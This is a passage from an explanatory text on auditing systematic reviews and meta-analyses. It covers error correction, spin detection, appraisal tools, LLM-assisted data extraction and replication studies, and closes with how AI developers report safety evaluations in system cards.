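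Suppose one reader writes to the authors about E and another writes about F. The authors can truthfully reply to each that, with that one correction, the interval still includes 1, so the increase is not statistically significant. But with both corrections, the interval excludes 1, and the trials point to an increase in harm of about 30%.

Errors can also cancel out. If F had had the same result and standard error as E, replacing E with F would have left the risk ratio at 1.05. Removing E without adding F would have changed it to 1.22 and made the review less accurate. An auditor should therefore make all the corrections together and report that result first, then show the effect of each correction separately. If the authors dispute a correction, the auditor can report the result with and without it. For example, if they accept adding F but dispute removing E, the auditor would report both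 1.13 and 1.30.

The abstract's phrase "no increase in harm" was too strong even for the uncorrected result, because the interval ran from 15% less harm to 30% more. The claim that albumin was safe was too strong for the same reason.

The corrected result is still 1.30 in a random-effects analysis, because the five trials differ no more than chance would explain. But it has weaknesses too. Without trial A, the interval would start at 1.00, and the trials may themselves be biased. A fair summary would be "The trials suggest that the drug increases harm." An auditor who said the drug had been proved dangerous would overstate the evidence as badly as the reviewers did.

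### Recording the discrepancies

*Identifying spin bias of nonsignificant findings in biomedical studies* (O’Leary, La Rosa and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-step way to document mismatches between an article's text and its data. The reader first follows each result from the tables, figures and supplementary files through every mention in the text, then records each discrepancy, quoting the text exactly. Two people do this independently and discuss any differences, and a third verifies the evidence.

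The method was developed for studies rather than reviews. In an audit of 26 clinical studies of smokers who switched to e-cigarettes, 7 were found to contain spin about results that were not statistically significant. In one, a table showed no significant difference in blood pressure between e-cigarettes and cigarettes, but the discussion said e-cigarettes affected blood pressure less. In another, the text described differences as significant when the figure it cited showed they were not.

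The method works just as well for a review. An auditor who adds columns for cause and size would have the following record of the invented example:

| Evidence | In the published review | Cause | Effect on the risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E's report describes an active comparator | Analysis of "placebo-controlled trials" includes E | Misclassified inclusion | 1.05 becomes 1.22 |
| F is on the list of included studies and reported the harm | Analysis leaves out F without a reason | Omitted study | 1.05 becomes 1.13 |
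| Interval of 0.85 to 1.30 | "No increase in harm" | Conclusion too strong for the result | None |
| Recomputed risk ratio of 1.05 | 1.06 | Probably rounding | Negligible |

The exact quotations are the most useful part, because a reader who disagrees with the auditor can see what the disagreement is about. However, the method cannot detect every kind of spin. As O'Leary and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show when a review gives too much prominence to a minor outcome. Even then, every sentence about that outcome may agree with the tables. O'Leary and colleagues also say that the technique still needs testing and validation.

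Their article contains two errors of the kind they were looking for. They write that two of the studies called a non-significant finding significant in the discussion section, but their table places both statements in the results sections. More seriously, they treat the fact that over 66% of the test results in their own review were not significant as evidence that e-cigarettes and cigarettes do not differ in their effects on the heart and blood vessels. This is the same mistake as concluding "no increase in harm" from an interval that reaches 1.30.

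### What AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS ask

Instead of auditing a review, readers can rate it with a published appraisal tool. This takes much less work, but the tools mostly assess the reviewers' methods, not whether their conclusions are correct.

AMSTAR 2 has 16 questions, including whether the reviewers had a protocol, searched thoroughly, listed the excluded studies and rated the risk of bias. Shea and colleagues regard seven of the questions as critical. They advise against adding up a total score and instead suggest four levels of confidence:

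| Confidence in the review | Critical flaws | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | None or one |
| Moderate | None | More than one |
| Low | One | Any number |
| Critically low | More than one | Any number |

Shea and colleagues say that a highly rated review provides "an accurate and comprehensive summary" of the available studies. The rating can't establish this, because no question in the checklist on AMSTAR's website requires the appraiser to compare a number with its source, recalculate an estimate or check the conclusion against the tables.

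One question is whether at least two reviewers extracted the data. A review also passes if two reviewers extracted data from a sample of the studies, agreed on at least 80% of it and left the rest to one person. This is not one of the seven critical questions, so a review can get a high rating even if one person extracted all the data and nobody checked it.

The invented review of harm could pass all 16 questions. Two reviewers might have extracted the data from E and both overlooked the comparator, or one might have persuaded the other that it didn't matter. Another question is whether they described the comparison treatments in detail. If their table of study characteristics listed E's comparator as an active drug, they would pass that question even though the table showed their mistake. An alert appraiser might notice this, but the checklist has no instruction to change the rating because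 of it.

A review with correct results can still get a bad rating. If the reviewers neither registered a protocol nor listed the excluded studies, the review has two critical flaws and is rated critically low.

ROBIS, the tool by Whiting and colleagues, comes closer to an audit. The appraiser can first check whether the review addresses the question at hand. The appraiser then looks for possible bias in four areas: the eligibility criteria, how studies were found and selected, data collection, and the synthesis. The last step is to judge the review as a whole, including whether its authors took any problems into account when they interpreted the results. A review of badly biased trials can still earn a good rating if its authors are frank about the bias.

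An appraiser using ROBIS might catch both errors in the invented example, since the tool covers whether reviewers kept to their criteria and whether the synthesis is missing data. But the appraiser would have to read the report of trial E to learn about the comparator, and could complete the form without reading it.

ROBIS also leaves more to the appraiser's judgement. In a pilot test, two people rated eight reviews on five points each and agreed on 26 of the 40 ratings. They agreed on 18 of 20 for Cochrane reviews but only 8 of 20 for the others. They disagreed most often about the synthesis, which they rated differently in five of the eight reviews. Most disagreements were between "unclear" and a definite answer, and Whiting and colleagues suggest that poor reporting in the reviews explains some of them. Still, an auditor mainly interested in the synthesis should not rely on one person's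 ROBIS rating.

Two experienced raters took 15 to 32 minutes per review to apply AMSTAR 2, not counting reading time, so tools like it are a sensible way to choose which reviews to audit. Errors are more likely when only one person extracted the data or the protocol is missing, so either is a good reason to look further.

### What software and language models can check

For an audit, a short script can recompute a pooled estimate, compare study counts and flag any trial whose result changed sign between two tables. It can also test a result without the trial data. For a risk ratio, multiplying the two ends of the confidence interval and taking the square root should give the estimate, apart from rounding. In the invented review, √(0.85 × 1.30) is 1.05. Data-collection systems can also compare two people's extractions.

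The difficulty is getting the numbers into the software. Only 4% of the 300 sampled reviews came with the data files used in their analyses, so an auditor usually has to copy values from tables and plots. Large language models, AI systems that read and write text, can now do much of the copying.

Lloyd, Del Sol Calderon and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, to extract data from 220 meta-analyses for their umbrella review (a review of reviews), *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*. Two people independently checked the model's work on 25 randomly chosen meta-analyses, and a third settled their disagreements.

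| Task | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data, all fields | 998 of 1,075 | 92.8% |
| Extracting sample sizes | – | 96.7% |
| Extracting effect estimates | – | 94.6% |
| Extracting confidence intervals | – | 91.3% |
| Answering AMSTAR 2 questions | 371 of 384 | 96.6% |
| Statistics and inferences in written summaries | 144 of 150 | 96.0% |

The team's threshold for relying on the model was 90% accuracy, which they describe as higher than earlier studies reported for people. But 77 errors in 25 meta-analyses is about three each. If the other 195 meta-analyses were similar, their extracted data contain around 600 uncorrected errors.

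An auditor could not safely recompute a result from data of this quality. A meta-analysis of five trials needs five effect estimates and five confidence intervals. At the accuracy that Lloyd and colleagues measured, the chance of getting all ten right is slightly under a half if errors are independent. They measured accuracy on results from published meta-analyses, and trial reports can be harder because they often give several versions of the same result. But they ran the extraction in October 2025, and newer models may do better.

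The same accuracy is much more useful for finding values a person should check. Suppose a review's tables contain 1,000 values, of which 20 are wrong, and a model extracts the same values with an error rate of 7%. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the tables and the model will disagree on about 90 values, including nearly all 20 mistakes. The auditor can then look up 90 values in the trial reports instead of 1,000. This method misses an error when the model and the reviewers make the same mistake, for example when both take a figure from a trial's abstract that differs from the one in its results section.

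The model's high accuracy on AMSTAR 2 is less helpful to an auditor because the questions do not test whether the tables support the conclusion. The ratings may also depend on how strictly people apply the questions. Lloyd and colleagues report that 209 of the 220 eating disorder meta-analyses failed the question about considering the risk of bias when interpreting the results. Im and colleagues report that only 2 of 16 knee surgery reviews failed it. Eating disorder reviews may be worse on this point, but a difference that large suggests that the two teams applied different standards. A model's ratings can therefore closely match one team's and still differ from another's.

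None of these figures measures how well a model detects spin. Of the six errors that the team found in the written summaries, five were wrong effect sizes or confidence intervals and only one was a false inference. But the published summary of research on COVID-19 and eating disorders, which the model drafted, contains a questionable inference that the people reviewing the summaries did not remove. It says that one study found no significant change in symptoms, "suggesting a discrepancy between perceived and measured deterioration". The standardised mean difference was 0.44, with an interval from −1.30 to 2.18. This interval is compatible with a large change in either direction, so the study cannot show that patients were wrong about getting worse.

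Researchers could test how well a model detects spin by taking abstracts that accurately describe their results and changing one phrase in half of them, for example from "may reduce" to "reduces". They would then know which abstracts were inaccurate, and could count the changes the model missed and the accurate abstracts it wrongly flagged. This test would not cover spin by omission, but it would be cleaner than comparing the model's ratings with people's, because people disagree with each other, as the two raters of the blood pressure meta-analyses did.

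An auditor can ask a model to list possible mismatches in the form that O'Leary and colleagues use, with each result beside the exact sentence it may not match. A person can check each pair in a minute or two and will easily spot any quotation the model invented. Someone still has to compare the abstract with the main results independently, because the list may leave out the worst mismatch.

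## How often audits find errors that matter, and how reliable audits are

Auditors find mistakes in most of the reviews they check closely, but correcting the mistakes usually changes the main result very little. In the audits described here, the share of pooled results whose direction or statistical significance changed after correction ranged from none to a quarter. Much of that variation comes from how the auditors chose the reviews, what they checked and what they counted as a change. Some of the apparent errors were the auditors' own mistakes.

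### Recomputing results from a review's own figures

The audit that takes the least work is to pool the numbers a review reports and check whether they give the published result. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this for 4,095 meta-analyses in the VITALITY study, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, and matched the published result in 3,902 (95.3%). They allowed a difference of only about 0.01 in the estimate and in each end of the confidence interval. Most of the failures seem to come from missing or inconsistent details in the reviews.

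But all of those meta-analyses included at least one retracted trial, and most of the retractions involved problems with the data. When the team removed the retracted trials, the statistical significance changed in 16.0% of the meta-analyses and the direction of the effect changed in 8.4%. One meta-analysis of 19 trials had found more nausea with the drug droperidol than with granisetron, with a risk ratio of 1.36. The three trials that remained after the removals gave a risk ratio of 0.94, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.33. Both results were calculated correctly. The reviewers were often not at fault either, since 523 of the 847 affected reviews were published before any of their trials was retracted.

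Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, tried the same check on more ordinary reviews. They started with 296 of the 300 reviews from November 2020 whose reporting the same group had examined earlier. In 175 of these, the forest plot came from Cochrane's RevMan software, which prints nearly all the inputs, so the team assumed that the results would reproduce. They recalculated the first meta-analysis in each of the other 121:

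- 104 came within 10% of the published estimate and interval width
- 7 did not
- 10 lacked usable data

Another 11 results would have failed if the threshold had been 5% instead of 10%. No recalculated result changed direction or significance. The article reports this as none of 121, but the team could recalculate only 111.

Nguyen and colleagues did not check any of the inputs against the original trials, so copying errors would not have shown up.

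Recomputing can also produce a mismatch when nobody has made a mistake. Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, re-analysed the published data from 39 meta-analyses of sexual signals, such as plumage and songs that attract mates. Six of the 39 (15%) switched from an unclear effect to a clear one. The VITALITY team had copied each review's statistical method, but Pollo's team mostly applied their own model, and changing the model can widen or narrow an interval. In one case the published interval began at −0.01 and the new one just above zero, while the estimate stayed at about 0.2. Pollo and colleagues sensibly regard that result as replicated, although it counts as a change under their own definition.

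### Going back to the original studies

Checking the data extracted from the original studies takes far longer than comparing results tables with conclusions, and finds far more errors. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, reviewed the early research and found error rates of up to 50%.

In the largest check of this kind, *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) examined 201 reviews of side effects published between 2015 and 2020, with 829 meta-analyses and 10,386 trial entries. They compared each entry with the trial's article, its registry record and the manufacturer's website, and could not reproduce 1,762 entries (17%). Two thirds of the meta-analyses and 85% of the reviews contained at least one such entry.

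| Type of error | Entries | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 867 (49%) | The number was wrong. One review entered 482 cases of heart failure instead of 68, because 482 patients had stopped treatment |
| Ambiguous | 526 (30%) | The auditors could not find the number or work out where it came from |
| Zero assumption | 221 (13%) | The trial did not report the outcome, and the reviewers entered zero |
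| Misidentification | 115 (7%) | The reviewers left out an eligible trial, included an ineligible one or counted one twice |
| Mismatching | 33 (2%) | The numbers were right but in the wrong group |

Some of the ambiguous entries may be correct, since reviewers sometimes get figures from a trial's authors and forget to say so. Without the ambiguous entries and the assumed zeros, 1,015 errors remain, or 10% of all entries.

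The team then corrected the 288 meta-analyses that had errors but no ambiguous entries. The corrections changed the significance of 19 results (6.6%), making ten significant and nine non-significant, and changed the direction of the effect in 10 (3.5%). A few changes were drastic, such as an odds ratio that fell from 3.82 to 0.93. Another 275 meta-analyses had no errors, so significance changed in only about 3% of the 563 whose correct result the team could establish.

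Side effects are hard for reviewers to report accurately because the events are often rare, so missing even one can change the result. If two patients on a drug die and one dies in a comparison group of the same size, the risk ratio is 2. A reviewer who misses one death in the drug group gets a ratio of 1.

An error can also matter without changing the direction or significance of a result. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* describes a meta-analysis of hospital admissions for heart failure in which the reviewers had swapped the two groups of one trial. Correcting the swap raised the risk ratio only from 0.73 to 0.78, still a clear benefit. But I², the share of the variation between trials that chance does not explain, rose from 0 to 46%. The error had made the trials look more consistent than they were, and inconsistency can lower a GRADE certainty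 rating.

In ecology, Pollo's team extracted 5,703 results from 246 original studies, without knowing which results each meta-analysis had used. They could compare individual results for 30 meta-analyses. In 14 of the 30, the published values matched the new ones on average. Many published values were about the right size but had the opposite sign. The meta-analyses also missed an average of 16% of the relevant results in the studies they used, and at least 10% of the relevant studies.

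These problems affected the pooled results less than one might expect. When Pollo and colleagues put in the new values and the missing ones, 5 of the 41 meta-analyses (12%) switched between a clear effect and an unclear one. However, they had checked only about a fifth of the original studies, so most of the data in the corrected analyses were still unchecked. For 15 meta-analyses they could repeat the comparison using only studies they had checked, and 3 of those changed (20%). That is probably the better estimate, although the sample is small.

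A meta-analysis's pooled result can be reproducible from its printed effects but not from the original studies. In *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research*, Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues (2026) examined three meta-analyses of whether a weak electric current through the scalp helps people learn or recover movements. They reproduced all three pooled results from the effects printed in the meta-analyses. When they recalculated the effects from the original studies, following the meta-analysts' described methods, the pooled results fell from 0.59 to 0.54, from 0.62 to 0.45 and from 0.66 to 0.42. The meta-analysts had often used a different outcome from the one they named, such as the change in a score instead of the score itself.

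| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the review's own figures again | Calculation errors, undisclosed methods, mismatches between text and forest plot | Wrong inputs, missing or ineligible studies |
| Extract the data again from the included studies | Copying errors, swapped groups, wrong outcomes, double counting | Studies that the reviewers never found |
| Screen the included and excluded studies again | Ineligible inclusions, wrongful exclusions | Studies that the reviewers never found |
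| Run the search again and screen the results | Eligible studies that the reviewers missed | Unpublished studies that no database lists |

None of these checks can establish that the original trials are honest or well conducted.

### The REPRISE replication

*Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), the final study of the REPRISE project, combined several of these checks. It covered ten reviews of health treatments chosen from the same sample of 300. Two information specialists repeated the database searches. Two experienced reviewers then repeated the screening of full articles, the data extraction and the calculations for the first meta-analysis in each review.

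These four replicators began without knowing the reviews' results, working from descriptions of the methods that a coordinator had taken from the published articles. After they submitted their own results, they saw the originals, and members of the team investigated the differences, sometimes with help from the original reviewers. This allowed the team to separate the reviewers' mistakes from their own.

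The searches were the hardest part to reproduce. One specialist's record counts differed from the published ones by more than 10% in 25 of 43 searches, and the other's did in 21 of 43. The two specialists' counts differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches, even though both ran the same published strategies. Some of the mismatch therefore comes from the databases and from small choices in how to run a search. The replicators screened only articles that the original reviewers cited, so the study cannot show whether the reviewers missed any eligible trials.

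The two reviewers screened 185 articles and disagreed with the original decision on 13. They found 27 discrepancies across the 40 reports from which both they and the original reviewers had extracted data.

| Cause | Screening | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator gave the replicators wrong or incomplete criteria | 4 | – |
| Replicators' own errors | 3 | – |
| Unclear criteria or rules in the published review | 4 | 7 |
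| Original reviewers' errors | – | 3 |
| Differences in reading values from graphs | – | 7 |
| Trivial software differences | – | 9 |
| Unknown | 2 | 1 |

More than half of the screening disagreements came from the auditors' side, and the team traced none to a clear mistake by the original reviewers. The reviewers made three errors, all in data extraction, including counting participants twice.

Hamilton and colleagues classed a meta-analysis as not fully replicable if the estimate or the width of its interval differed by more than 10%. They called a difference meaningful if the direction or statistical significance changed.

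| Result | Replicators blinded | After unblinding and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Not fully replicable | 8 of 10 (interval 49% to 96%) | 5 of 10 (24% to 76%) |
| Meaningfully different | 1 of 10 (1% to 40%) | 0 of 10 (0% to 28%) |

The auditors caused the one meaningful difference. The original reviewers had excluded a study because it followed patients for much longer than the others, and the coordinator had not told the replicators this. (According to the article, the replicators wrongly excluded the study, but the explanation makes sense only if they wrongly included it.) If the team had stopped at the blinded stage, they would have reported that the review's conclusion changed, even though the original reviewers had made no mistake on that point.

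However, the final figure of zero depends on which estimated data the team included. In one meta-analysis, they had estimated some results from survival curves that lacked the information needed to do this accurately. When they removed those estimates, the pooled result was no longer statistically significant. In another, they added a study whose averages they had to estimate from medians and ranges, and the pooled effect reversed direction. With these two changes, 2 of the 10 results differ meaningfully from the originals. The abstract mentions neither analysis.

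Unblinding may also have made the auditors too willing to agree with the original reviewers. They changed 10 of their 13 disputed screening decisions after learning the reviewers' decisions. The auditors had caused only seven of the 13 disagreements, so at least three of the changes were in disagreements that came from unclear criteria or had an unknown cause. The original reviewers may have explained what they meant, but another reader of the same article could still have decided differently. The blinded figures therefore overstate the reviewers' errors, but the results probably depend on unwritten rules more than the unblinded figures suggest.

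### Mistakes in other audits

Few audits measure their own errors as carefully as REPRISE did. In the study of side effects, double-checking showed that the four auditors' extraction error rates ranged from 0.5% to 5.4%. If an auditor with a 5.4% error rate checks 1,000 entries, of which 100 are wrong, the auditor will misread about 49 of the 900 correct entries, so about a third of the apparent errors will be false alarms. Xu and colleagues went over the data several times to remove such mistakes, but someone working alone on one disputed review may not.

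Judgements are harder to audit than numbers. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, a panel rated the risk of bias in physical therapy trials without seeing the Cochrane reviewers' ratings. The panel's members agreed only moderately with each other (score 0.55). Their agreement with the Cochrane reviewers on whole meta-analyses was −0.29 (interval −0.81 to 0.35), which is no sign of agreement better than chance. In ten cases the Cochrane reviewers chose "high" and the panel chose "unclear".

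The results of the brain-stimulation audit also depend on the auditors' choices. The smaller pooled effects of 0.54, 0.45 and 0.42 come from analyses limited to effects the auditors could recalculate using the described methods. For the third meta-analysis, that left only two of six effects. Adding effects they had matched by trial and error changed the pooled results to 0.70, 0.40 and 0.65. The first is larger than the published 0.59, and the third is almost identical to the published 0.66. Only the second meta-analysis looks clearly inflated in both analyses. Alsalti and colleagues acknowledge that they made subjective decisions, and some of their coding was not checked by anyone else.

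The ecologists also had to guess which results each meta-analysis should have included, because many had vague or contradictory inclusion criteria. Pollo made these decisions, and his colleagues checked them for only about 10% of the studies. The team also assessed some of its own members' meta-analyses and concedes that this may have introduced unconscious bias.

### Why the rates differ

Hamilton and colleagues applied their definitions to three earlier audits of reviews with binary outcomes, including Ford's audit of irritable bowel reviews and *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, which concerned hip replacement.

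| Reviews audited | Not fully replicable | Direction or significance changed |
|---|---|---|
| Irritable bowel drugs | 31% | 25% |
| Hip replacement | 50% | 0% |
| Side effects | 42% | Under 10% |
| REPRISE, after unblinding | 50% | 0% |

The shared definition makes these figures easier to compare, but their denominators may differ. The figures for side effects seem to refer only to the 288 meta-analyses that contained errors. If so, including the 275 error-free ones would lower the 42% to about 21%.

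Hamilton and colleagues also compare two rates of reviewer error that measure different things. Their own rate, 11%, is the share of discrepancies that were reviewer errors (3 of 27), while the 17% from Xu's team is the share of all trial entries that the team could not reproduce. The closest REPRISE equivalent to Xu's rate is 3 errors in 40 reports (7.5%), which is near the 10% of Xu's entries that had a definite error.

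Chance could explain much of the remaining variation. If corrections changed the direction or significance of 6.6% of meta-analyses, a sample of ten would contain no such changes about half the time. Even at a true rate of 25%, this would happen about 6% of the time. REPRISE is therefore good evidence against the idea that most pooled results are wrong, but a sample of ten is too small to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 15%.

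The definitions are also crude. REPRISE measured percentage differences in risk ratios on a logarithmic scale, so a change from 1.02 to 1.03 counts as nearly 50%, although it is too small to matter to doctors. A change in significance can be just as trivial, as in the ecology meta-analysis with an interval starting at −0.01. But REPRISE would not count a halving of a treatment's benefit as meaningful if the result stayed significant.

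The choice of reviews probably matters more. To qualify for REPRISE, a review had to report its full search strategies, the number of records from each search, the studies in its first meta-analysis and the data for each one. Only ten of the 300 reviews were suitable. Reviewers who report their work this thoroughly may well make fewer mistakes than average. But the meta-analyses also had to contain no more than ten studies, which would tend to make each error more influential. In the VITALITY study, removing retracted trials was more likely to reverse the effect in a meta-analysis of ten studies than in one of 20 or more (odds ratio 2.63).

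An audit's reliability also depends on whether the auditors knew the original numbers. Xu's team copied each figure from the review before looking for it in the trial report. This helps an auditor trace a strange number to its source, but knowing the number can bias how the auditor reads the report. The replicators in REPRISE extracted data without seeing the original numbers, but they produced many differences that weren't caused by reviewers' errors.

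### Which reviews attract audits

Many audits begin because someone doubts a result. Critics counted the trials missing from the HPV vaccine review because they already distrusted it, and Rausch and Haidt examined Ferguson's meta-analysis because it contradicted their own view. Alsalti and colleagues were not disputing a particular result, but they took the first three eligible meta-analyses they found that had strong implications for clinical practice or many citations. They rightly decline to generalise from these three to the rest of the field.

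Auditing reviews that look suspicious is a sensible way to correct errors but a poor way to estimate how common they are, especially if auditors are less likely to publish when they find nothing wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reviews contain an error serious enough to change the conclusion. Critics audit 40 reviews that look suspicious and find a serious error in 16. They publish all 16 of those audits but only 8 of the 24 that found no serious error. Two thirds of the published audits will then report a serious error, although only 5% of the 1,000 reviews have one.

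Many audits may go unpublished. In *Systematic reviewers' perspectives on replication of systematic reviews*, a survey from the REPRISE project, 54% of 409 reviewers said they had replicated a systematic review, but only 22% had published a replication in the previous five years. The gap is hard to interpret because only 9% of the people invited took part, many of them counted updating a review as replicating it, and some may have published a replication more than five years earlier. Of the 89 who had published one, 47% said it supported the original review, so confirmations do get published. The survey gives no comparable figure for unpublished replications, so it can't show whether auditors tend to leave confirmations unpublished.

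Researchers can avoid most of this by choosing the reviews before anyone knows which ones contain errors, and by committing to publish whatever they find. *The REPRISE project*, a 2021 protocol, set out its replications in advance, starting from a random sample of 300 reviews. But requiring good reporting then reduced the sample to ten. The reviews most in need of an audit may be the ones that nobody can replicate because they report too little about their methods.

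## What AI developers publish about their safety evaluations

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause or assist serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Most leading AI developers describe their evaluations and summarize the results in a system card (also called a model card or model report), published with a new model. Like a systematic review, a system card gathers many results and draws a conclusion from them. But the developer picks the tests, runs or commissions them, decides which results to publish and writes the conclusion about its own product.

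### From test scores to a threshold

Safety evaluations take several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red-teaming, testers try to get the model to do something harmful. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help, often in a randomised trial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, included a private benchmark of 33 questions about bioweapons and a controlled trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon.

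Developers often state their conclusions in terms of a capability threshold, the point at which they would consider a model's abilities dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both treat a model as high-risk if it could substantially help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons. Testing this directly would mean asking novices to build a weapon, so developers test the model on related skills instead, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. They then have to decide what score would be worrying.

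*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of how a developer might interpret a test score. Science and engineering undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. The developer decides in advance to treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because real laboratory work is harder than answering the questions. A score above 60% would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill and would lead to further testing.

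The score also depends on how hard the developer tries to get good answers out of the model, which researchers call elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with another set of invented results:

| How the developer ran the test | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 47.3% | 42.1% to 52.5% |
| With additional software to guide the model | 52.6% | 47.9% to 57.3% |
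| With that software, more time and the best of five answers | 63.7% | 58.9% to 68.5% |

If the 60% threshold applied to these results, the first two rows would rule out the dangerous skill, but the third would not. A developer who published only the first row could report every figure correctly and still reach a conclusion that the full results do not support. The developer should include the third row and explain that it may be too pessimistic, because a novice would not know which of the five answers was best.

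Finally, the developer weighs the results of all the tests together. There is usually no formula for this, so an auditor cannot recalculate the conclusion as they could a pooled estimate. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) accept that developers may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement to fixed rules while the science of evaluation is young.

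### How a system card compares with a review

Most parts of a systematic review have a counterpart in AI evaluation, but developers publish only some of these counterparts. An evaluation record is the full set of an evaluation's runs, settings, scores and exclusions, and developers usually keep most of it internal.

| Part of a review | AI counterpart | Normally public? | Where the likeness fails |
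|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Thresholds and test plans fixed beforehand | In part | No register shows when the developer fixed or changed them |
| List of eligible studies | Every evaluation run on the model | Only those the developer chose to describe | Outsiders cannot search for the others |
| Excluded studies | Discarded runs, model versions and settings | Rarely | Many are failed or preliminary runs that nobody would count as a study |
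| Results table | Scores on each test, with any comparison scores | Usually, in varying detail | One company produced the results, not many separate teams |
| Published conclusion | Statement on whether the model reached the threshold | Yes | It rests on judgement, not on a pooled estimate |

AI developers differ in how much of their evaluation protocol they publish. Reed and colleagues report that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds in advance but uses them internally, whereas Anthropic publishes a threshold for individual benchmarks. Neither company explained what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating, so readers can't tell whether it would have reached the same conclusion whatever the scores were.

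The second row describes the most serious obstacle to an audit. Critics of the HPV vaccine review could look for missing trials in registers and regulators' files, but if a developer ran ten tests and described eight, an outsider would have nowhere to look for the other two. One company's results can also all share the same mistake. If its staff are poor at elicitation, every score in the card will be too low, and more tests will not correct this.

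Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's results by repeating a test on a released model, whereas nobody can repeat a vaccine trial to check a table in a systematic review. In OpenAI's system card for o3, a model from April 2025, o3 scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory procedures. The older o1 also scored 59%, so the new model seemed no better. Each question in that version had one correct option. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find all the correct options, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The early version may have been too easy to show a difference between the two models.

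OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out, so this was not concealment. The case shows how much an independent retest can add. Outsiders can't run one with a private benchmark or an unreleased version of a model, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed card may not let others reproduce all the results.

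### STREAM and three cards from 2025

STREAM is a checklist for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was made and graded, elicitation, the results, the comparison scores and the interpretation. Some apply only to tests with human graders and others only to tests graded automatically. An assessor rates each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, using only information in the model card. Developers may withhold dangerous details without lowering their rating if they show them to an independent body and include that body's statement about them in the card.

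With a card that met all the criteria, an auditor could check several things that correspond to the failures found in reviews:

- whether the developer set the score that would count as worrying before or after running the test
- whether the tested model was the one released, and which safeguards were active
- how many times the developer ran the test, and how uncertain the result is
- whether other settings gave higher scores
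- what results would have changed the conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed with it

The question about safeguards matters because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it could answer correctly, and a determined user might get past the refusal. Testing a version without safeguards avoids this problem, but that version can score lower for other reasons. In OpenAI's card for o1, the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that removed the refusals also made the model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

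Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three cards from spring 2025. For most tests, two of them scored the card separately, and all three then settled the differences. They also sent their ratings to the companies and considered any objections. The table gives the test in each card that met the most criteria at least partly:

| System card | Best-reported test | Criteria at least partly met |
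|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Questions on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology research tasks | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-related knowledge (tied) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Other tests in the same cards did worse. For a set of long-form questions on biological risks, OpenAI's card met 8 of 22 criteria.

Much of the information that developers left out was of a kind that another developer had published. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no intervals. Of the 23 criteria, eight were met in full by at least one test across the three cards, and another eight were met only in part. No card met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would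 have overturned the conclusion.

Some of the gaps could change how a reader sees the risk. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores for the same six tests. The model beat the experts on three and roughly matched them on the others, although the virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, most readers would get a quite different impression from learning that the model is as good as an expert than from learning only that it is better than the previous one.

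All three assessors had helped to write STREAM, the standard they were applying, and they accept that other people could reasonably score some criteria differently. The three cards they chose predate the checklist and were unusually detailed for the time, and the assessors looked only at chemical and biological benchmarks. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, so these percentages are a poor guide to cards published in 2026.

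### Who ran the tests, and with what access

STREAM covers the test but has much less on the people who ran it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that every evaluation report also state who the evaluators were, what access and time they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. They also ask for the evaluation's scope, methods, assumptions and limitations, and the reasons for important choices. An auditor could then see, for instance, that an outside evaluator had only a few days with the model, or tested only a version that refused dangerous questions.

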